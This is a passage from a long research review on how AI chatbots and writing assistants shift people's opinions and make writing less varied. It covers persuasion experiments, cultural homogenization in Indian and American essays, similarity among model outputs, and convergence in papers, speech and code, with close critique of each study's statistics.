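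In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated their opinions a second time, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

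A small part of the change in opinion can therefore last for most of a year, but most of it fades. Daily conversations with a chatbot might renew the effect before it fades, but these experiments did not test that.

### Slant and flattery in AI search

*AI-Supported Information Seeking*, posted in August 2026, describes a preregistered experiment closer to an ordinary search than to a debate. Participants used an AI to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The researchers randomly varied whether the information favoured or opposed the system, and whether the AI's tone was neutral or highly sycophantic (flattering to the user).

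The slant of the information strongly affected opinions of ranked-choice voting. Sycophancy had a smaller but significant effect of its own. People who had already heard of ranked-choice voting were less affected by either, which is consistent with the voting experiments.

The slant had more effect on people who assumed that machines are more objective than humans (the "machine heuristic"), but less on those who already trusted AI. Perhaps people who trust AI from experience also have a better idea of when it goes wrong.

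Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that participants did not prefer greater sycophancy. Demand for flattery may therefore be weaker than people assume when they expect a chatbot trained on users' ratings to become more flattering over time.

### Learning an AI's bias

An AI's answers can also influence people who have already formed their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "sad" for 65 per cent of new sets.

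The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If 53 of every 100 answers are "sad" and nothing in the faces shows which ones, a network is right most often if it always chooses "sad". When the researchers trained it on random answers with that small imbalance, it always chose "sad". When they added the same imbalance to otherwise accurate answers, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. A keyboard that shows only the most likely words can exaggerate a small majority in the same way.

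A new group then judged each set, saw the biased network's answer, and could change their own. When the two answers differed, participants changed theirs 32.7 per cent of the time. In a separate test with no partner, people changed only 4 per cent of their answers.

The participants also picked up the network's bias towards "sad". They had answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time beforehand. During the experiment, their first answers for each set, given before they saw the network's answer, were "sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average and 61.4 per cent in the last block. People who saw other humans' answers showed no such increase.

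This network was much simpler than a language model, and judging faces at a glance is very different from forming a political opinion. But the experiment shows that people can carry an AI's bias over to cases where they have not yet seen its answer. It tested one round of a feedback loop, and the researchers did not complete the loop by training another network on the new group's answers.

### Effects on different scales

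Epstein's 43.8 per cent for one spoken answer and the 10 points for a conversation with GPT-4o measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The first is the percentage increase in the number of people choosing a candidate. In a group of 100 who start evenly split, it means about 22 extra votes for that candidate.

The same participants also marked their preference on a scale from −5 to 5. Their average moved from 0.61 to 1.70 towards the favoured candidate. Because that scale is 10 points wide, the equivalent on a scale from 0 to 100 is:

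(1.70 − 0.61) / 10 × 100 = 10.9 points

A small change in preference can produce many extra votes because people near the middle have to choose one candidate or the other. The table converts several results in the same way, including one from the experiments with opinionated writing assistants.

| Experiment | Result as reported | Points on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| One spoken answer about Australian candidates | 43.8% more support | 10.9 |
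| Slanted answer box above balanced results | 38.6% more support | 8.9 |
| Writing with an assistant that favoured standardised testing | Nearly half a point on a five-point scale | About 12 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o about British policy | About 10 points | About 10 |
| Pro-Harris chatbot talking to likely Trump voters | 3.9 points | 3.9 |

Even the converted figures can't be ranked. The Australian candidates were almost unknown to the participants, while most Americans had an opinion of Trump. The answer bot figures are before-and-after changes, whereas the British ones are differences from a control group. People may also use a five-point scale differently from a 100-point one.

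The average effect also depends on which participants are included. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points overall, but by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation removes the units, but makes the result depend on how much the participants' opinions varied.

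These figures therefore don't show that answering a question influences people more than suggesting text does. Comparisons within a single experiment, such as the one between a conversation and a written message, are more reliable, but none of these experiments compared an answering system with a writing assistant on the same topic.

### How answering differs from suggesting

When a chatbot openly argues for a candidate, people can more easily see that they are being persuaded, which gives them some protection. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the strongest warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party reduced the change in belief by 28 per cent. People who saw that warning also wrote more and argued back more. But most of the persuasive effect remained, and the Americans in Lin's experiment shifted their views even though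 they knew the AI's purpose.

The answer bot results are less consistent on whether noticing bias reduces its effect. The slanted answer box raised support by 12.5 per cent among people who noticed bias and 44.4 per cent among those who didn't, but after six spoken answers the two groups moved by about the same amount. Most people using writing assistants did not notice the slant, and warning them made no difference.

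Influence may also depend on who does the writing. A chatbot makes the argument for the reader, while someone who accepts an inline suggestion puts the argument into their own essay. In the experiment on standardised testing, accepting suggestions had more effect than reading a list of the AI's arguments, so a suggestion may need fewer words than an answer to have the same influence. Agents that send messages for the user, such as OpenAI's Dots (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026), can remove the step of accepting a suggestion.

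Conversations contain far more text than suggestions. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, in about 6.5 replies averaging 294 words each. The version limited to human length and speed wrote about 350 words and made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, but its effect was about 10 points, compared with 14 for the unrestricted AI. Cutting the text by about four-fifths removed only 30 per cent of the effect. The first few claims seem to produce much of the effect, which helps to explain how a single spoken answer of about 30 words could sway people who knew little about the candidates beyond a short biography of each.

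People usually have access to other sources, but the experiments differed in how much of that material participants could see. In the British election experiment, alternating the search results between opposing sides removed the effect of slanted rankings, but a slanted answer box still moved votes when the alternating results were directly below it. With the voice assistant, one opposing answer among six reduced the increase in support from 65.8 to 50.0 per cent, but one among four made almost no difference.

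The political chatbots argued for one side, with no opponent in the conversation. Vargiu and Nai point out that real campaigns contain many competing messages and that voters can ignore a chatbot. Voters can also check its answer elsewhere, but a ready answer gives them less reason to. In Epstein's first experiment, people who saw an answer box clicked 21 per cent fewer search results.

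## Indian and American writers using the same AI suggestions

Most of the writing experiments described so far drew their participants from one country, and in several the researchers chose the slant of the suggestions. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave ordinary AI suggestions to Indian and American writers to test whether the suggestions help Americans more than Indians, and whether they lead Indians to write more like Americans.

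The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans, each of whom had lived in one country all their life. Everyone wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words each. Some wrote without AI, while others got suggestions of up to ten words at the cursor from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, whenever they paused. The prompt included the topic but not the writer's country. In a trial, adding "Give American suggestions" to the prompt made little difference, because the model already offered Western examples until the writer typed something Indian.

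The four tasks follow the "cultural onion" of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who pictured culture as layers around a core. A favourite food stands for the symbols of a culture, a favourite public figure for its heroes, and a favourite festival for its rituals. The core is values, which people seldom put into words. The remaining task, writing an email to ask a boss for two weeks' leave, was meant to bring these out.

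### Time saved and suggestions accepted

| | Indians without AI | Indians with AI | Americans without AI | Americans with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24 | 36 | 29 | 29 |
| Average time per task | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Share of text from the AI | – | 53% | – | 42% |
| Suggestions accepted per task | – | 25% | – | 19% |
| Tasks with an edited suggestion | – | 63.5% | – | 59.4% |

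The suggestions cut average writing time by 35 per cent for Indians and 30 per cent for Americans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans gained more. They divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions that person accepted, and Indians scored lower on this measure.

That measure would show a gap even if the suggestions helped everyone equally. Suppose two people each write 60 words in three minutes, but one accepts two suggestions and the other accepts four. The first scores twice as high per suggestion because the calculation uses total writing speed, not the speed gained from the suggestions. Dividing the seconds saved by the share of text from the AI gives about 1.9 seconds per percentage point for Indians and 1.7 for Americans, but expressing the savings as a percentage of each group's time without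 AI reverses the order. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that either group saved more.

The finding that Indians edited suggestions more often is also doubtful. The researchers drew 100 random samples of tasks for each country and compared the samples as if each were a new observation, which can make a tiny gap look significant. With 144 Indian tasks and 116 American ones, a 4-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could easily explain it. The number of edits is also a poor measure of influence, because the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed often kept a suggestion's framing when they reworded it.

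Indians relied on the AI more than Americans did, and a later experiment found the same. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave similar tasks to 73 Indians and 76 Americans. The AI supplied 44 per cent of the Indians' text and 18 per cent of the Americans', though the two groups edited suggestions about equally often. English is a second language for most Indians, which may make ready-made phrases more useful to them. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research showing that people outside the West tend to trust AI more.

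### How alike the essays became

To compare essays, the researchers used an OpenAI model that represents a text's meaning as a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|), where |a| is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + …

For the two-number lists (1, 2) and (2, 1), this gives (2 + 2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0.

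Agarwal and colleagues compared every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 when neither group had AI suggestions and 0.54 when both did, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Essays also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. The significance tests overstate how certain these results are, because they treat every pair of essays as independent. The 2,784 pairs of essays written without AI came from only 53 people, so one unusual writer affects many pairs.

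The researchers then trained a simple statistical program to predict a writer's country from the embedding and tested it on essays not used in training. It was correct for 90.6 per cent of essays written without AI and 83.5 per cent of those written with it, so national differences survived in most of the AI-assisted essays.

The differences between Indian and American writing nearly disappeared from the leave requests, where accuracy in identifying the writer's country fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Guessing "Indian" for every AI-assisted request would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Writers didn't need to mention a national dish or festival in these emails, so the drop suggests that style changed as well as subject matter, though the sample was only 65 emails. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since errors measured by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts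 in both countries.

### What people named and how they described it

Suggestions could change which foods, festivals and people a writer names, or how the writer describes them. The paper illustrates the first possibility with an Indian who means to name the Bollywood actor Shah Rukh Khan but accepts the suggestion of Sylvester Stallone. The model's first suggestion to Indians was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for the festival, and nearly all the public figures it suggested first were Western.

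There is little evidence that the suggestions changed Indians' answers. None of them ended up writing about the first public figure suggested. About 13 per cent chose Christmas without AI and 14 per cent with it. Three chose sushi with AI and none without it, but if three of the 60 Indians would have chosen sushi anyway, chance would put all three in the AI group about one time in five.

The paper reports that the share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54 per cent without AI to 44 per cent (16 of 36) with it. But in the full list of answers in its appendix, 23 of the 36 (64 per cent) chose an Indian figure with AI. Several people picked Khan or the former president A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, so the list contains only 16 different Indian names, and the researchers seem to have counted names instead of people. After correction, the share is slightly higher with AI than without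 it.

The descriptions better support the idea that something was lost. One Indian participant who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. A participant who wrote with AI called the festival "a time filled with happiness and warmth". Another participant, writing without AI, explained that they cook biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eat it with lemon pickle and date chutney. Someone writing with AI praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices" and the way it "melts in my mouth", phrases that could describe almost any dish.

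Agarwal and colleagues chose these examples and don't report how common the pattern was. Different people wrote the essays, so some of the contrast may come from differences between the writers. Some AI-assisted essays are detailed, including one about Ugadi, a south Indian new year festival, in which the family offers a special dish to the gods before eating it.

*Fluent but Foreign*, a follow-up by Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), shows more clearly that names and descriptions can change separately. The researchers gave the same tasks to Indians using Sarvam-M, a model trained for India. The model's first suggestions for foods and public figures were non-Indian 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers told it that the user was Indian, every first suggestion was Indian. The descriptions stayed generic, with lines like "spices that tell a story", so a developer who checked only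 the names would miss the remaining problem.

### Whether the writing became Western

Greater similarity between Indian and American essays doesn't show which group's writing changed, so Agarwal and colleagues compared essays when only one group had AI. AI made Indians' essays 0.22 standard deviations more similar to Americans' unaided essays, and Americans' essays 0.12 more similar to Indians' unaided ones. The researchers conclude that the suggestions mainly pushed Indians towards American styles. But they don't report testing whether the difference between these shifts could be due to chance, and Indians took more text from the AI, which would have changed their writing more in any case.

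If AI had moved Indians towards American writing and left Americans where they were, the rise would have stayed at about 0.22 when Americans had AI too. It was 0.44, so the AI-assisted essays from the two countries must share something that unaided American essays lack, most likely the model's own way of writing.

Vocabulary range fits the Western reading better. Without AI, Indians used fewer different words relative to the length of their essays than Americans did. With AI, they matched the Americans, whose figure hardly changed. But a model with a vocabulary about as varied as the Americans' would produce the same result. A wider vocabulary also doesn't rule out the loss of unpredictable words that Arnold and colleagues found with phone keyboards.

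In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by varying the style of the AI's text. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American workers write to a supervisor in their own languages. Each person wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft, and one with an indirect and apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted apologies, polite forms of request and similar markers, which were more common in the emails that Japanese participants wrote alone.

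With the direct draft, Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer markers per 100 words than when they wrote alone. With the apologetic draft, Americans used 4.9 more. One American wrote "I apologize for the inconvenience during your busy schedule" before asking the boss to reconsider a decision. Drafts closer to each country's own style changed the count by about 0.5 or less. People therefore moved towards the style the AI offered, whether or not it was Western.

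Sakai and colleagues emphasise that drafts had more influence when they clashed with the writer's culture, but this is mostly because people kept so much of the drafts. On average, between 87 and 95 per cent of the words in the finished emails came from the draft, and a draft that already resembles someone's style can't change their writing much. The experiment probably also overstates everyday effects. The researchers picked the drafts that differed most in style and analysed only people who had asked for both, which excluded 36 per cent of the Americans but only 3 per cent of the Japanese.

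Americanisation may still be the usual outcome if the most popular models produce American-style writing by default. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that AI-assisted papers from other countries moved closer to American scientific writing after ChatGPT's release, even when the comparison excluded AI-assisted American papers. The 2025 experiment with Indian and American writers can't show how general this effect is, because it tested one model in one language on a few dozen people from each country.

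### Adapting suggestions to the writer

If writers follow whatever style a model offers, a model with a local style should preserve local writing. In a first test, reported in *Fluent but Foreign*, the Indian model Sarvam-M did only slightly better than GPT-4o. Essays written with its help had an average similarity of 0.575 to essays that Indians wrote alone, compared with 0.559 for GPT-4o. Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian raised the figure only to 0.578. The groups that wrote alone and with GPT-4o had 24 and 36 people, the same sizes as in the first experiment, and may be the same people.

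Sarvam-M's developers built it on Mistral, a model not designed for any particular region, and the extra training seems to have damaged some of the information about India in the original model. On questions about Indian etiquette, accuracy fell from 61 per cent for Mistral to 35 per cent for Sarvam-M, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. One question asked whether a dinner guest could pass the salt with only the left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral answered correctly, but Sarvam-M did not. The researchers suspect that models like this are trained on too little original Indian text because developers often rely on material translated from English.

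The language of a request also affects the style of the model's writing. Sakai and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for emails in Japanese and English. Drafts requested in Japanese averaged 10.5 markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for those requested in English. When an Indian writes in English, the language of the request doesn't distinguish them from an American.

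Agarwal and colleagues propose asking users for samples of their own writing. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested this with 176 people, half of whom received suggestions matched to a short sample. Writing with AI lowered people's sense that the text was theirs by about 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. Matching restored about 0.43 points, but it also raised the AI's share of the text by 5 percentage points. A possible drawback of matching is therefore that writers accept more suggestions, even though each one may do less harm. The experiment didn't measure cultural style.

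Personalisation can also reduce people's sense of ownership over their writing. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 46 people in which the AI based some writers' suggestions on passages they had highlighted in their reading. Those writers edited less and felt less ownership than people whose AI used the full articles. They had started highlighting to feed the AI instead of to understand the articles. The trial personalised content, so a system that learned only a writer's style might not have the same effect.

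Gao and colleagues tried to make writers more selective without changing the suggestions. Before the tasks, some participants saw a bar chart of an AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions about subjects such as family, trust and religion. The AI's share of the text was 24 per cent for people who saw the chart and 36 per cent for those who didn't, and it was lower with the chart among both Indians and Americans. Essays by people who saw the chart were also less alike, with an average similarity of 0.46 instead of 0.53. Earlier warnings had failed to stop opinionated assistants from changing people's views, and Gao and colleagues did not measure whether the chart could.

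The order of the steps mattered a lot. Two other groups answered the survey questions themselves before seeing the AI's values. Neither group relied on the AI significantly less than people who saw no chart, and their essays were, if anything, more alike, with similarity scores of 0.58 and 0.60.

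## Whether language models make writing and ideas more alike

GPT-4o's suggestions made essays by Indians and Americans more alike, but there was little evidence that they changed which festivals or public figures the Indians wrote about. Anyone who claims that AI makes everyone write or think the same therefore has to specify whether the wording, the topic, the argument or the writer's opinion has become more alike. For example, a supporter and an opponent of nuclear power might both call it "a pivotal part of the energy landscape", while two opponents might object for different reasons, one because of waste and the other because of cost.

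In early experiments, AI help reduced the variety of a group's writing. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) found that argumentative essays varied less from author to author when people wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another, as described in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026). Each author had a good reason to use the ideas but couldn't see the loss of variety from their own story alone.

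### Measures of variety

Many studies measure similarity as Agarwal and colleagues did for the Indian and American essays, with a score that mixes wording, topic and argument. Other measures capture less but are easier to interpret.

If researchers can score texts for a trait such as complexity, they can calculate the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If three writers' texts score 2, 5 and 8, the variance is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. If an AI edits the texts and the scores become 4, 5 and 6, the variance falls to 0.67, although the mean is still 5.

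For ideas, researchers can calculate an effective number:

effective number = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is the share of idea k.

Two equally common ideas give an effective number of 2. If one has a 90 per cent share and the other 10 per cent, the effective number is about 1.4.

All these measures compare texts with one another. The variety of words within a single text can't show whether authors are becoming more alike, because they could all be using the same large vocabulary.

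### Answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked a chatbot, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

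Answers to different requests had similarity scores of only 0.1 to 0.2, but a metaphor about time would differ from an advertisement for phone cases no matter who wrote them. Jiang and colleagues describe this range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a fairer comparison using answers from 43 of the same models. They looked at pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 per cent of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same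 request.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a chart in which metaphors about time form two clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the 43 models' metaphors by content, they found a river in 90 per cent of answers and weaving in just 3 per cent. The rest were many different metaphors, each of them rare. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and found an effective number of 6.2 ideas. Much of that variety came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9.

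Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers than the models did. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and many human writers might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers people submitted.

### Arguments from models and people

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared five leading models with human writers. They gave the models the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates, for which invited contributors had written 1,039 short essays. An AI judge identified each essay's main argument and decided which arguments substantially overlapped.

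The researchers called an argument unique if nothing else in a sample of up to five essays matched it. Suppose nine people write about a question and only two make the same argument. If one of those two is in a random sample of five, the other has a 50 per cent chance of being left out. The expected share of unique arguments is then (7 + 2 × 0.5) / 9, or 89 per cent. Across the real debates, 65.3 per cent of the contributors' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'.

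In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene but giving up on total sterility. Two of the nine human contributors made the same argument, and others wrote about the history of advertising, cultural differences in hygiene, and religious purification.

The study's design probably exaggerates the gap. Kim and colleagues chose one representative argument for each model, which hides some of the variety in that model's answers. Newspaper editors also tend to invite contributors who disagree, so five contributors are likely to offer more arguments than five ordinary readers would. But the models also repeated each other's supporting points. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0 per cent of people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'. People more often cited a particular case,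 such as flooding during Hurricane Sandy, while the models tended to use general statements that could fit many debates.

When Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays with central claims as different as possible, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45 per cent (GPT) and 82 per cent (Gemini). However, a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that the human contributors had made. All five models together produced 98 per cent of the arguments that several people had made, but 68 per cent of those made by only one person. The arguments that a reader would miss by relying on the models are therefore mostly unusual ones.

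Schaeffer and colleagues got a similar result with metaphors. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Why models give similar answers

Many researchers have blamed the lack of variety in language models' output on the training that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into a chatbot. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) traced much of that lack of variety to the base model.

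Researchers tested the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* on four models at successive stages of training. Answers were already very alike after the first stage of instruction training. The later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, made them only a little more alike.

To test whether instruction training had created this sameness, the researchers trained a small base model on about 1,000 examples that taught it how to present a metaphor but included no metaphors about time. When asked about time, the trained model still most often called it a river. River remained the most common answer, at 48 per cent, after they added one example calling time a sandwich. It took five to seven copies of that example to change the model's answers, whereas a single example of an already common metaphor made that metaphor much more common.

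Base models' answers also became more alike when the researchers changed only the prompt. After the opening "Here is a metaphor about time", the base version of Llama 3.1 produced comparisons as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before that opening, 87 per cent of its answers compared time to a river. For two other base models, 85 and 76 per cent of answers compared it to a thief.

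Predictive keyboards have the same bias towards likely words, but this bias doesn't fully explain which metaphors the models use most. In a preliminary check, how often a metaphor appeared in the training text did not by itself predict which one a model would use most. Fortier and colleagues studied only small models in detail, and only five metaphor topics.

Later training may still make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues gave essays to six automatic evaluators, including two reward models, which developers use to score a model's answers during training. All six tended to rate essays with common arguments above those with rare ones. A developer who trains a model to score well with such evaluators could unintentionally make the model's arguments less varied.

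### Essays, edits and peer reviews

Similar answers from models make people's writing more alike only if people use those answers. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 GPT-4o-mini to use as they liked. In the second group, 28 people used it mostly for information or advice, and 27 had it write much of their essay.

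Heavy users' essays were 68.9 per cent more likely to take no side than essays written without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 per cent of the essays written without AI were neutral, for example, about 51 per cent of the heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less like their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without AI.

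The heavy users chose how much to rely on the AI, so this comparison is not randomized. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness might write a neutral essay and also leave more of the work to a chatbot. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but it would measure the effect of access rather than of heavy use. The light users' essays resembled those written without AI, which could mean that light use is harmless or that these writers already knew what they wanted to say.

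The same paper has a better-controlled test of editing. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and comments to three recent language models. The models changed the essays more than the students had and moved them in a common direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. The students' own revisions were small and altered the essays in different ways.

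Some edits damaged the argument. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked to correct the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the reason but kept the conclusion. The models also removed many personal pronouns and anecdotes.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edited essays moved in a common direction and also became less diverse. The common direction alone wouldn't have made them more alike, since essays that all move the same distance in the same direction remain as different from one another as before. But the experiment measures the edits the models proposed, and a student who read them might have rejected some.

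To study AI use at work, the researchers examined peer reviews for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Detection software had classified 21 per cent of its reviews for 2026 as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one by an AI. In their abstract, they report that the AI reviews gave scores one point higher on average, but the averages in their results are 4.43 for AI and 4.13 for people, a difference of 0.3.

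Human and AI reviews differed more in their criteria than in their scores. Human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while AI reviews were 136 per cent more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work. If more reviewers use similar models, authors may face the same few criteria. But the study compares the average AI review with the average human one, so these figures don't show that AI reviews are more alike than human ones. The reviewers who used AI may also have differed from those who did not.

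### Published writing and speech

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, 2025) looked for homogenization in more than 880,000 texts. They measured the monthly variance in writing complexity in Reddit stories, local news articles, and computer science abstracts from January 2018. The variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

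The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. Variance in the computer science abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, though the researchers estimate that it fell nearly three times as fast afterward. They also tested whether earlier AI use, as estimated by detection software, helped predict later variance. It did for the stories and the abstracts but not for the news. The result for stories is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months to predict each month and had only 83 months of data.

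Sourati and colleagues tested this more directly by having three language models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT. The variance in complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent, depending on the texts and the model. Most of the polished texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to their originals, so their style became more alike while their content stayed much the same. But a text can score highly even after a serious change in meaning, since swapping "perks" and "cons" alters very few words.

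Kosch and colleagues found a different pattern in the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. Words were longer in 2024–26 than in the three years before, and the vocabulary within each paper was about 19 per cent more varied. They interpret the richer vocabulary as evidence against homogenization, but variety within each paper is weak evidence of whether different papers use the same words.

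Their count of shared phrases is a better test. They repeatedly drew 25 papers from each year and calculated the percentage of four-word sequences that appeared in at least two of them. The figure stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 per cent for about a decade, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 per cent from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 per cent in 2026. AI doesn't explain the rise well, because it began before authors could have used ChatGPT and ended when ChatGPT use was probably most common.

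This measurement is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the count showed shared phrasing falling in recent years, but Kosch and colleagues then found that much of the shared text was the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in far more papers in some years than in others.

CHI authors picked up some words that chatbots favour, though not always for long. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell back to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. Authors may have dropped "delve" because it became a well-known sign of AI writing, so its decline doesn't mean they stopped using AI.

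Words that chatbots use unusually often have also spread to speech. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) analysed more than a million hours of recordings and reports a shift in the use of these words after ChatGPT's release. According to Kosch and colleagues, the researchers compared the trend in academic podcasts with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT. Speakers can't paste in a chatbot's sentence as writers can, which suggests that some of them have learned the words. But people can all adopt a few new words and still speak as differently from one another as before.

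### Similar code, different methods

Wording and ideas are easier to separate in computer code, because two programs can use the same names and layout but solve a problem in different ways. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website.

Many of these programs set a "seed", a number that makes random steps repeatable. Almost any number would do, but programmers often choose 42, a reference to a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT came out to 91.9 per cent in May 2026. The share grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and about 1.2 points a month afterwards.

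Burtch then measured differences in the code's literal text and in its method separately. The average difference in text between programs in the same contest had been steady at about 0.78. After ChatGPT's release, it began to fall by 0.0017 a month, or about 0.07 over three and a half years. Most of the convergence was in routine choices such as variable names and ways of loading data. Calls to machine-learning algorithms did not become more alike, and there was no measurable convergence in overall methods.

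Burtch attributes the pattern to what people delegate. A contestant may tell an AI which algorithm to use but let it name the variables, so the names become alike while the algorithms stay varied. The essay experiment fits this explanation, since people who let the AI do much of the writing produced similar essays, while those who used it for advice did not.

The evidence that methods stayed varied is weaker than the evidence that the text converged. The difference between methods changed by an estimated −0.0007 a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.0021 to 0.0006, which includes a decline as fast as the one in the text. Contests with more AI-written comments also had slightly more similar methods on one of two measures. Kaggle rewards people for beating their rivals, so they have more reason to try something different than an employee who only needs a working program.

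### Topics and opinions

Few studies have measured whether AI narrows the range of topics people write about. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, a 2024 paper by Hao and others cited by Abdulhai and colleagues, found that AI use increased individual scientists' output and citations but reduced the range of topics scientists studied as a group. In the research on reactive writing, people were more likely to discuss a topic after an assistant suggested it. If many people receive the same suggestions, their essays should cover more of the same topics, but a suggestion can also add a topic few of them would have thought of.

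There is even less evidence on opinions. The neutral essays about money don't show that heavy users held neutral opinions, because GPT-4o judged only the texts. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI versions of people's paragraphs made the writers seem more extreme, the opposite of the effect on the essays about money. The writers in Röttger's study had already stated a position for the AI to work from, while some of the essay writers had the AI write the whole text from a question.

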